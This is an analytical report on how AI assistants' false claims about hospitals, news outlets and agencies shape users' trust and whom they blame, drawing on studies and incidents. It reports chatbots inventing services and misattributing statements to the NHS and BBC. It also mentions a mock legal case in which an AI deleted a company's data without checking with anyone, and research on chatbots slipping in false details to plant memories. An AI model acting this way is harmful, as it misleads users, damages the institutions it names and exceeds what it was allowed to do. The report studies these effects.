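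Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in two preregistered experiments on public sector decisions, with 1,509 participants in total. Participants made decisions about the employment of Dutch schoolteachers, using files in which a prediction of a teacher's performance conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

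Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment found a different bias, *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. They also describe a study of judges in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required judges to consult computerised risk scores before deciding on bail. Releases rose at first, but within a few years the judges had largely gone back to their old habits.

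Experts can also resist correct advice from an AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first judgment was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their judgment 86% of the time.

These studies suggest that people resist an assistant when they have their own view, when they have seen it fail, or when they think their case is special. Few of these conditions apply to a question about a hospital's opening hours, because the user has no view of their own, may not have noticed the last wrong answer, and is asking about hours that are the same for everyone. Selective adherence is the most worrying finding for institutions with a poor reputation. Someone who already thinks the council wastes money would probably find an invented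 example of waste easy to accept. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment concerned individual teachers, not institutions.

### When staff deny the claim

When an institution disputes an assistant's answer, the user has two sources that contradict each other. Imagine a woman who asks a chatbot where to get a sore eye examined and reads that her local hospital has a walk-in eye clinic on Saturday mornings. She takes two buses to get there, and the receptionist says the hospital has no such clinic. The woman shows her the answer on her phone, and the receptionist says it is wrong.

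She now has to decide whether to believe the chatbot or the receptionist. The chatbot may have invented the clinic, or the receptionist may be new, misinformed or trying to keep the queue short. Her conclusion depends on how often she thinks staff deny things that are true. Let *p* be how sure she was, before she arrived, that the clinic existed, and *d* her estimate of the chance that a receptionist would deny a clinic that exists. If there is no clinic, the receptionist will certainly say so. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her confidence that the clinic exists should now be *pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*).

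Suppose she was 85% sure that the clinic existed. If she thinks receptionists wrongly deny a service 5% of the time, her confidence falls to 22%. If she has had bad experiences with hospitals and puts the figure at 30%, she is still 63% sure, and she goes home thinking that the hospital probably turned her away from a service it offers. Even the more trusting visitor leaves thinking there is about a one in five chance that this happened, when she arrived with almost no such suspicion.

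The percentages are invented, and people don't actually do this calculation. But it shows how the same honest denial can settle the matter for one person and deepen another's distrust. It also shows why a confident chatbot answer harms the hospital, since a higher *p* leaves more suspicion after the denial at any level of trust.

Jones and colleagues' participants learned to rely less on a bad adviser through feedback from the experimenters, who had no stake in the answer. A hospital's denial of a claim about itself is also feedback, but the hospital is a party to the dispute. Jones and colleagues say that future research should test feedback from sources that people don't fully trust, and the receptionist is such a source.

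The receptionist also has less to say. "We don't have one" is a complete and correct answer, but it offers little argument. In the experiment with human advisers, the model's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and contained mathematical arguments far more often. Being right did help the human advisers, who won 65% of final disagreements when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. The advisers were also strangers with no special knowledge, whereas a receptionist works in the building, so many visitors will presumably take her word.

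Showing the visitor the official list of clinics would help more than repeating the denial, because she can check the list herself. This is harder for an archive, which may have no complete list to show. Asking the chatbot again is a poor test because it may repeat its mistake, as Carnegie Mellon's ScottAI did when a user questioned it, although Gemini eventually changed its answer about the missing will.

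### The feature that ChatGPT invented

A company can make the false claim true, an option that hospitals and archives usually lack. Soundslice, a website, turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) explains that the site's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported.

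Adrian Holovaty, the founder, was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and found that it told people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played. According to PC Gamer, he told 404 Media that about five to ten such images had arrived each day for a month or two. Though the images were few, many of the people who sent them were new users whose first experience of the product was a failure.

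Holovaty wrote that ChatGPT was "making us look bad" by setting false expectations. He considered putting disclaimers across the site but decided to build the missing feature, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year. He was glad to add a useful tool but felt that ChatGPT had forced him to build it.

Holovaty's account shows that a number of people acted on the false claim, but not whom they blamed. He quotes no complaints, and he learned of the problem from images in a log. Some users may have concluded that ChatGPT was wrong, and others that Soundslice's scanner was bad. A user who blamed the scanner and left without writing in would be a case of believed error.

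### When a chatbot and a clinician disagree

Patients now often come to their doctor with an answer from an AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 19% of US adults said they use chatbots to interpret lab results or medical tests. Research on what happens next mostly concerns diagnosis and treatment, where the doctor, rather than the AI, may be wrong. It is therefore only indirect evidence about false claims such as the invented clinic, and it measures attitudes to doctors, not hospitals.

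*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes the clearest case in which the chatbot was right. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms. One had radiating pain, and the AI suggested shingles. A doctor saw no rash and recommended an additional breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient trusted the first doctor less afterwards but kept seeking medical care. If the doctor had overlooked a plausible diagnosis, part of the loss of trust was deserved.

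Most disagreements in the interviews were milder and did little damage. A patient with inflamed gums had read in an AI answer that irrigation might relieve the pain. When the dentist recommended extraction, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. Other participants asked for an explanation or saw another doctor.

Agreement between the AI and the doctor tended to strengthen trust. In a survey of 546 people that followed the interviews, those who reported more agreement also trusted doctors more, as did those who said AI had helped them understand a diagnosis. But Ding and Wang surveyed people only once, so those who already trusted doctors may have noticed agreement more. All the respondents used AI, and they rated chatbots almost as highly as doctors as a source of health information (3.66 versus 3.82 out of 5).

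*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes one of two experiments in which nobody established who was right. In this experiment, led by researchers at Penn State University, 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. The doctor then consulted an AI system for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier. They may have been reacting partly to the doctor's need to consult an AI at all. The situation is different when a patient brings in a chatbot's answer, because the doctor didn't ask for it.

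The other experiment is much larger, covering more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about medicines and readily recommended tests. Among patients who had access to it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a base of 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

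In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of other patients. They also found communication less smooth, and slightly fewer were very satisfied (83.3% against about 86%), although the difference in satisfaction was not significant. Yet hospital records showed that they bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests at the same rates as other patients.

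The drop in intended compliance is suspiciously large. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If they alone caused a fall of 5.5 points across the whole group, their intention to comply would have fallen by about 32 points. More likely, chatbot users were overrepresented among the people who answered the survey. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents were a selected group. The trial also didn't compare good advice with bad. Doctors in China have long overprescribed antibiotics, so a patient who questioned a prescription may well have been right to do so.

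The evidence is thinnest for the case that matters most here, in which the chatbot is wrong and the clinician is right. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* found in interviews that when the two conflicted, patients trusted the chatbot less. But these patients had a serious illness and a doctor in charge of treating it, and they used their doctors' explanations to check the chatbot. People with a minor complaint and no regular doctor might respond differently. None of these studies randomly varied whether the chatbot was right and then measured trust in a clinician who contradicted it. The tools for measuring this are also immature. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* began work on a questionnaire because no validated measure existed.

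A clinician can correct a wrong answer only if the patient mentions it. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 78% of 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Several of Ding and Wang's interviewees presented the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts because they were afraid of seeming to distrust the doctor. A survey for the booking company Zocdoc, published by KEYT, found that more than one in five patients had hidden their use of AI, though Zocdoc has a commercial interest in the subject. In the Chinese hospital trial, by contrast, 81% of the chatbot users who answered the survey said they had told their doctor. Patients who keep quiet may leave still believing the false claim, and their doctor may not know why they seem unconvinced.

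## How people lose track of where a claim came from

A patient can keep believing a chatbot's claim about a hospital long after forgetting where they read it. If they come to think the hospital made the claim, they will hold the hospital to something it never said. This is *source confusion*, which means remembering or assuming the wrong origin for a piece of information.

The dominant explanation of such mistakes comes from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*. In their account, people infer where a memory came from because the memory has no label recording its origin. They use features such as sights and sounds, time and place, feelings, and traces of their own thinking. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday examples, such as working out whether one took a pill or only thought about taking it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025),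 in *The AI Memory Gap*, explain that when these features are too alike to identify the source, people rely on rougher cues, such as how familiar something feels or how easily they can process it.

An assistant's answer about a hospital has few distinctive features to help people remember where they read it. A hospital's own website has a logo, a layout and photographs, and a receptionist has a voice. A chatbot displays visiting hours, recipes and tax deadlines in the same typeface and even tone, so one answer seems much like another in memory. Often the most distinctive thing in the answer is the hospital's name. Weeks later, someone may remember only the visiting hours and the name, and assume the hours came from the hospital because it is the obvious source.

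This is an inference from the theory, which also suggests that people may remember the source of a claim better when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a search summary. Typing a question into a chatbot takes some effort, and remembering that effort could help people remember where the answer came from. A search summary appears unrequested, on the same page as a link to the hospital's real website, so its readers have less to help them remember the source.

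Some people never notice that an AI wrote the text, and others notice but forget within days. Someone can also remember that the claim came from an assistant and still assume the assistant was repeating the institution's own words.

### Not noticing the source

Many readers overlook a plain statement that an AI wrote the text in front of them. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults each read a short text about diets, food supplements or snacks. ChatGPT wrote all the texts, and about half of the participants saw a note directly below the text that said so. Of these 383 people, only 41.5% later said that the text had come with a statement of who wrote it, and only 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition did better.

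Participants answered the question after rating the text and drafting a message about it, so some may have seen the note and forgotten it within minutes. They also had no reason to look for an author. A person who has just asked ChatGPT a question knows at that moment where the answer is coming from, so the result applies better to search summaries and to AI text that people come across elsewhere.

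The note made no reliable difference to trust. Participants who saw it rated the text 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.38 among those who did not. People also rarely invented a source when the text gave none. Of the 391 participants who saw no note, 93% correctly answered that nobody had been named as the author, and only three mentioned a university or a scientific text. König and colleagues did not test texts that attribute their advice to a named institution. Such an attribution would give readers a wrong answer to choose.

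Sometimes nothing shows readers where a claim came from. In 2024 Apple added an optional feature to its newest iPhones that used AI to summarize groups of notifications. That December, a summary of BBC alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" (Willison, 2024). Mangione, accused of killing the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had.

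The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* explains that Apple's summaries appeared to come from news organisations' own apps, with the false headlines next to their logos. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false headlines that carried the BBC logo. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple's software also shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

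Even a reader with a flawless memory would have remembered the Mangione headline as the BBC's, because it appeared under the BBC's logo. That inference was reasonable, but Apple had designed the display that misled the reader. The BBC had sent the original alerts, and Apple's software wrote the false headline.

The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January 2025, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had created the summaries. Critics thought this did not go far enough, and later that month Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps. It kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics.

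Apple brought back news summaries in iOS 26, the next major version of its software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that the summaries now appear in italics and are labeled as Apple's. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, users also see a red warning about possible errors when they first turn the feature on. A month after the release, the site's reviewer had found no reports of new controversies.

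That is weak evidence that the label works, because the reviewer also found the summaries more accurate than before. Readers have less reason to complain when there are fewer errors, whether or not they notice who wrote the text. The label is a footer, much like the note that most of König and colleagues' participants missed, and people often only glance at notifications.

### Forgetting the source

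Before chatbots were common, researchers studied a related kind of forgetting among people who reach news articles through search engines and social media. In *News Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen (2019) used software to track which articles people opened, then asked them which outlet had published them. According to WARC, a marketing research service, the sample was 6,811 British adults, who were asked 10 to 48 hours after opening an article. People were far more likely to name the right outlet if they had gone straight to its site than if they had arrived through search or social media.

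The Reuters Institute's *'I Saw the News on Facebook'*, an earlier report from the same tracking project, found that fewer than half of people who reached a story through search or social media could name the outlet. Most did remember the platform, such as Google or Facebook, according to the Journalism.co.uk article *UK news brands are often ignored or misremembered when accessed via search*.

This is partly reassuring for institutions, because if people remember finding a story on Facebook, they may also remember getting a claim from ChatGPT. But a newspaper's name is easy to forget because it is usually separate from the story, whereas a hospital is the subject of an answer about its visiting hours. Anyone who remembers that answer well enough to use it must remember the hospital, but can easily forget the assistant.

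People correctly credited the BBC and the Guardian more often than other outlets. *Do people know where they get their news from?* (Nielsen, 2018) reports that accuracy also varied with how much of the article people had read, their interest in news, and whether the outlet was their main news source. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses. A person who reads the BBC every day and answers "the BBC" whenever they are unsure will often be right, but they would also credit the BBC with other outlets' stories. People could credit a famous hospital or agency with false claims in the same way.

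*Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 German speakers that separated memory from guessing. Participants imagined they were preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia. In a surprise test, participants saw the statements again, mixed with 42 new ones. They had to pick out the new statements and say which site each of the others had come from.

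Someone who picks the right site may have remembered it, remembered only that it was an AI and guessed among the three AI sites, or guessed entirely. Metzger and colleagues estimated how often each of these happened. For a recognised statement, let *c* be the chance of remembering the exact site, *d* the chance, failing that, of remembering whether the site was AI or human, and *g* the chance of guessing the right kind of site with neither memory. The chance of naming the right site is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*] / 3.

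For the AI sites, the estimates were 0.01 for *c*, 0.00 for *d* and 0.51 for *g*. The formula then gives about an 18% chance of picking the right site, compared with 17% for picking one of the six at random. For the human-written sites, *c* was 0.05 and *d* was 0.12, which gives about 22%. Participants had paid attention to the statements, since their estimated chance of recognising one was 79%, but they remembered almost nothing about who supplied them.

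Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may never have noticed the sites, so the experiment cannot distinguish forgetting from not noticing. The estimate of zero is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.06, so memory for AI authorship could have been about as good as memory for human authorship, though poor in either case. Reading 84 screenshots is also quite different from asking a chatbot one question that matters to you.

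Zindulka and colleagues tested people who had worked with a chatbot themselves. Their 184 participants produced ideas for tackling problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then a sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said whether each idea, and each sentence, had been their own or had come with AI support. The table shows the estimated shares of correct answers and participants' average confidence in their answers about the idea, from 0 to 100.

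| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 80 | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80 | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 79 | 89% |

The most revealing result is in the second row, where participants were right less often than if they had guessed between the two possible answers. This happened because they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own once they had put it into their own words, yet their confidence hardly fell.

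The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea. More than half said they used the writing style as a clue, and they may have attributed the idea to whoever wrote the sentence. Johnson and colleagues describe this kind of inference. Participants might have made fewer mistakes if the test had also shown them the original idea.

These participants confused the chatbot with themselves, not with an institution such as a hospital. But people reword claims when they pass them on, which removes the chatbot's style, one of the few clues to its authorship. A man who reads in a chatbot's answer that the hospital has closed its maternity ward will tell his neighbour in his own words, and he may not mention the chatbot. König and colleagues asked their participants to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read, and only 17 of 569 messages (3%) mentioned AI. About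 half of the writers had seen no note about ChatGPT and could hardly have mentioned it. Even if all 17 messages came from people who had seen the note, only about 6% of that group's messages mentioned AI.

The neighbour then has a claim about the hospital from someone he knows, with no sign that an AI assistant produced it. If he later blames the hospital for the closure, he is unaware of the claim's source because nobody told him, not because he forgot.

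Chatbots can also distort what people remember of other sources. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which slipping false details into a chatbot conversation increased false memories. The paper focuses on malicious chatbots, but an unintentional error could presumably have the same effect on someone who reads a hospital's leaflet and then discusses it with an assistant.

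None of these experiments showed people an assistant's false claim about a named institution and later asked them whether the assistant or the institution had made it. Together they make it plausible that people confuse the two sources, but they cannot show how common this is.

### Taking a citation as the institution's word

Even readers who remember an answer accurately can be wrong about who said something if the answer itself misstates it. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants. One error reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) was Gemini's statement that the NHS, Britain's public health service, "advises people not to start vaping" and tells smokers to give up by some other means.

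The first half of that statement is true only of some people, and the second half is false. In *Vaping to quit smoking*, the NHS recommends vaping to adult smokers as a way to quit, and says they are roughly twice as likely to succeed with a nicotine vape as with products such as patches or gum. It tells non-smokers and people under 18 not to take up vaping. Gemini's answer applied this last piece of advice to everyone and added a recommendation that the NHS does not make.

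A smoker who remembers that the answer came from Gemini can still conclude that the NHS opposes vaping as a way to quit. Gemini's sentence names only the NHS, and the word "advises" makes the claim sound like official policy. If a local stop-smoking service then offers the smoker a vape, the NHS will seem to contradict itself. A quick check of the official page might not correct the mistake, because the page does include advice not to take up vaping. The BBC's journalists caught the error but did not test how ordinary readers would have understood the sentence.

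The usual remedy is to add links to sources so readers can see who said what. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how people respond to such links. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations, which led either to relevant web pages or to random pages from other people's questions.

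Participants trusted answers more when they included citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. But participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. Even that figure overstates how much they checked, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, though this may be because sceptical people check more often.

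ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations did not show where the answers had come from. Any participant who took the linked page for the origin of the claim was mistaken, even if the page supported the answer.

Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. But participants who had checked a random citation gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citation. So a random citation can lose its effect once someone checks it, but very few participants checked.

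If people behave the same way with claims about institutions, a link to the NHS website beside Gemini's sentence would help the few who opened it and read the page carefully. For everyone else, it would make a false sentence more believable and strengthen its association with the NHS. This goes beyond the evidence, because Ding and colleagues measured trust in the answer and did not ask who participants thought had made the claim. Their citations were also numbers, so no institution's name was visible until somebody moved the mouse. A link that displays a hospital's name might make the error seem more authoritative, or it might prompt more people to check.

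Citations also often leave unclear which parts of an answer they support. When the BBC asked about Keir Starmer's promises to voters, Copilot ended its answer by crediting the prime minister with "a comprehensive plan" to tackle some of the country's most pressing issues. It gave no source for this judgment, but three of the four sources it cited for the answer were BBC News articles, and the BBC worried that readers would attribute the praise to the BBC. The praise isn't in any of those articles, but a reader would have to check all three to find that out.

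## How people divide blame between the AI, its developer and the institution it names

When an AI assistant's false claim about a hospital causes trouble, the person who relied on it can blame the assistant, its developer, the hospital or themselves. The closest survey evidence concerns news outlets. More respondents blamed the AI or the company behind it than blamed the outlet, but a sizeable minority held the outlet responsible for a claim it had not made.

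### How people decide whom to blame

The psychologist Bernard Weiner argued that people look for the cause of a bad outcome and react according to the kind they find. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985), he sorted causes by locus (whether they lie inside or outside the person), stability (whether they are likely to last) and controllability (whether somebody could have changed them). All three affect emotions such as anger, and stability also affects what people expect next time. *Attributional Thoughts about Consumer Behavior* (2000) applies the theory to customers. Stability influences how satisfied they expect to be with a product, and controllability influences whom they hold responsible and whether they retaliate.

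The woman who rode two buses to a Saturday eye clinic that a chatbot had invented cannot tell from her screen what caused the error. If she puts it down to a random slip by the chatbot, she will see the cause as outside the hospital and beyond its control, so she will have no reason to be angry with the hospital. If she thinks the hospital never updates its listings, she will see the cause as internal, lasting and controllable. She will then be angry with the hospital and expect it to let her down again.

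*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out a "path model" of how people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame. In this model, people ask whether someone caused the event and whether that person did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the person's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent the event and was able to do so.

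The first step is to identify the cause, and for that the woman needs to know that chatbots invent things. In an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' association, 37% did not realise that AI tools can fabricate information or sources (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). Someone in that group would look for a cause at the hospital, such as a clinic that closed without notice or a receptionist who is wrong.

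The question of intention poses the greatest risk to the hospital. No engineer meant the AI to invent an eye clinic, but if the woman still believes that the clinic exists, she will see the receptionist's refusal as deliberate. According to the path model, she will then consider the hospital's reasons for refusing, such as saving money or keeping the queue short, and not whether it could have prevented the mix-up. She can therefore blame the hospital more harshly than if she had noticed the AI's error, although the hospital did nothing wrong in either case.

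If she does accept that the clinic never existed, how much she blames the hospital depends partly on what she thinks it was obliged and able to do. A hospital has a duty to tell patients what services it offers, and she may extend that to a duty to make sure everyone else describes those services correctly. She may also assume that a hospital can correct a chatbot's answer as easily as its own website.

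People may also blame the hospital more because it knows its own services. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which people judged actors with relevant knowledge to be more of a cause than ignorant actors who did the same thing. Participants also thought of more ways that a knowledgeable actor could have changed the outcome. A patient can easily imagine a hospital putting up a notice that it has no Saturday clinic, but few patients could say what an engineer at OpenAI should have done differently. It is unclear whether the finding applies to large organisations.

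Psychologists disagree about whether people take these steps in order. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, contrast "blame-late" models, in which people judge what someone knew and intended before blaming them, with "blame-early" models, in which people blame first and make those judgments afterwards. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, argues that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other. If blame comes late, proof that a chatbot invented the clinic should clear even a hospital with a bad reputation. But if blame comes early, a patient who already resents the hospital may accept the proof and find another reason to blame it, such as the lack of a notice.

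The path model did fairly well in a test with AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, intent, duty and ability to prevent the harm, then divided the fault in percentages. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the model predicts more fault for one with both a duty and the ability to prevent it than for one with only one or neither. The party the model ranked higher received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting equal blame. When two parties had identical profiles, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

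So two parties with the same causal role, duty and ability can still receive very different amounts of blame. A factor outside the model must explain the difference. In the eye clinic case, it could simply be that the woman can go to the hospital in person.

### The BBC and Ipsos survey

In May 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults for the BBC about errors in AI summaries of the news, and 36 people took part in workshops. The study, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, covered four types of error and gave different respondents different versions of some questions (a split sample). The table combines its main results, some of which Ponsford and the EBU and BBC also report.

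| Subject of the question | AI technology | AI providers | News providers | Government or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame for the error | 20% | 18% | 13% | – |
| Who should ensure accuracy, set the rules or carry responsibility | – | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| Whether the news source should be held responsible | – | – | 35% agree | – |
| Whether they would trust the original source less | – | – | 42% would | – |

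The share of people who hold the news provider responsible ranges from 13% to 35%, depending on the question. The 13% figure comes from asking respondents to choose a culprit, which makes them compare the parties. The 35% figure is the share who agreed that the source should be held responsible, and a person could agree with that while still thinking that the AI company deserves most of the blame. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them, and the 35% figure is for an "instinctive" reaction. The 13% is probably nearer to the share who see the outlet as the main culprit, and the 35% to the share willing to give it some of the blame. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* describes the BBC's finding in similarly mild terms, reporting that people of all ages held the cited source "at least partly responsible".

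The three figures in the first row add up to 51%, so at least about half of the respondents blamed none of these three parties. Many people may have no settled view about whom to blame when an AI summary is wrong. If so, the details of an incident could easily sway them.

The study found that errors that change the meaning of a story shift blame toward the named source. This is probably because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning looks like something the source might have published, while people would see a garbled date as a machine's mistake.

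When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France segment as if it were reporting. The link beside the answer led to a video from the British newspaper the Telegraph, so a reader who clicked on it would not have learned that the segment was satire. The journalist who graded the answer for the EBU and BBC study objected that Gemini was conveying false information "using the name of Radio France". The words did come largely from Radio France, and a reader could reasonably have wondered why the broadcaster covered a serious question so crudely.

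The corresponding errors about institutions would be ones like Gemini's false account of the NHS's advice on vaping. A misspelt street name probably makes the assistant look careless, but a coherent, false account of an institution's policy makes the institution look bad. The survey did not test such claims.

The 42% figure needs the most caution because respondents were predicting how they would react to an error, and people are often poor at such predictions. A survey question also draws attention to both the error and the source, while someone reading a summary may notice neither. Studies that measure trust before and after an error, or compare people who did and did not see one, give better evidence of a real loss of trust. The 42% figure is also higher than the 35% who would hold the source responsible. If both questions went to the same people, at least 7% would trust a source less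 without agreeing that it should be held responsible. That may be reasonable, since a reader who can no longer tell which words are the BBC's may become more careful with anything that carries its name.

The BBC also has an interest in the result. In their joint foreword, the EBU and BBC ask that publishers get more control over whether and how assistants use their content. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release, adds that broadcasters are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and the integrity of information. Evidence that AI errors damage innocent news outlets supports these demands. The foreword mentions the 42% and says that audiences hold news brands responsible, but it leaves out the 13%, so the least alarming figure is easy to miss. None of this makes the survey wrong, and an outside company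 carried it out.

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a companion survey for the BBC, reports that 63% of UK adults look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. Much of the survey was about media companies' own use of AI, such as cloned presenters' voices and machine-written articles. Holding a broadcaster responsible for its own AI is quite different from blaming it for Gemini's errors, though the survey is sometimes taken as evidence of such blame.

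People may blame hospitals and agencies differently from news outlets. An assistant that summarises the news usually starts from an outlet's article, so a reader has some reason to suspect that the article was wrong. An invented clinic may have no basis in anything the hospital published, which is a reason to expect people to blame the hospital less. But a hospital has a stronger duty to inform people about its own services than a newspaper has to inform them about an earthquake, and it knows those services better than anyone. A disappointed patient also meets the hospital's staff, whereas few readers ever speak to a journalist. These differences could lead people to blame the hospital more. The survey therefore supports the claim that some people blame a named institution for an assistant's error, but its percentages do not apply to a hospital or a tax office.

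A good reputation may protect an institution from blame less than one would hope. In the AOP survey that Reeves describes, more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI's answer, compared with about 25% of those who were neutral about the source and 10% of those who completely distrusted it. The survey shows a correlation, and publishers have a commercial reason to stress the value of their brands. If trust in the source does cause people to trust the answer, a respected hospital's name makes a false answer more convincing, and more people will arrive expecting the invented clinic, though they may also be slower to suspect the hospital of lying.

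### Where the blame goes when the AI can't bear it

The 20% who blamed the AI technology may also blame a person or organisation, because a program can't apologise, refund a bus fare or feel ashamed. Nguyen and colleagues tested a legal version of this problem with mock jurors, who each judged two of four cases. The cases included a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a company's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

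Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One of them wrote that the AI deserved the most blame because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". People who thought the AI systems they used every day had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI, so blaming it does not seem to depend much on thinking of it as a person.

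Participants did very different things with the AI's share of the fault. Three who handled it differently had all assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| Second division of the fault | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
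| Third participant shifted fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the deployer should answer for its AI, both the second and the third participants let some of the blame "leak" to others. Counted this way, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). But the second participant only kept the other parties' blame in proportion. If that does not count as a leak, the number falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

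A hospital could receive more of the blame for a chatbot's false answer just because a patient stops blaming the chatbot. Suppose she assigns half of the blame to the chatbot, 30% to its developer and 20% to the hospital. If she then decides that blaming a program is pointless and scales up the other two shares proportionally, the hospital's share doubles to 40%, even though she has learned nothing new about the hospital.

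The experiment can't show that this happens. None of its cases involved an institution that an AI had merely described, and the instruction that only legal persons can be at fault is specific to courtrooms. It also had no control group that divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some participants may have changed their numbers because they had thought about the case for longer.

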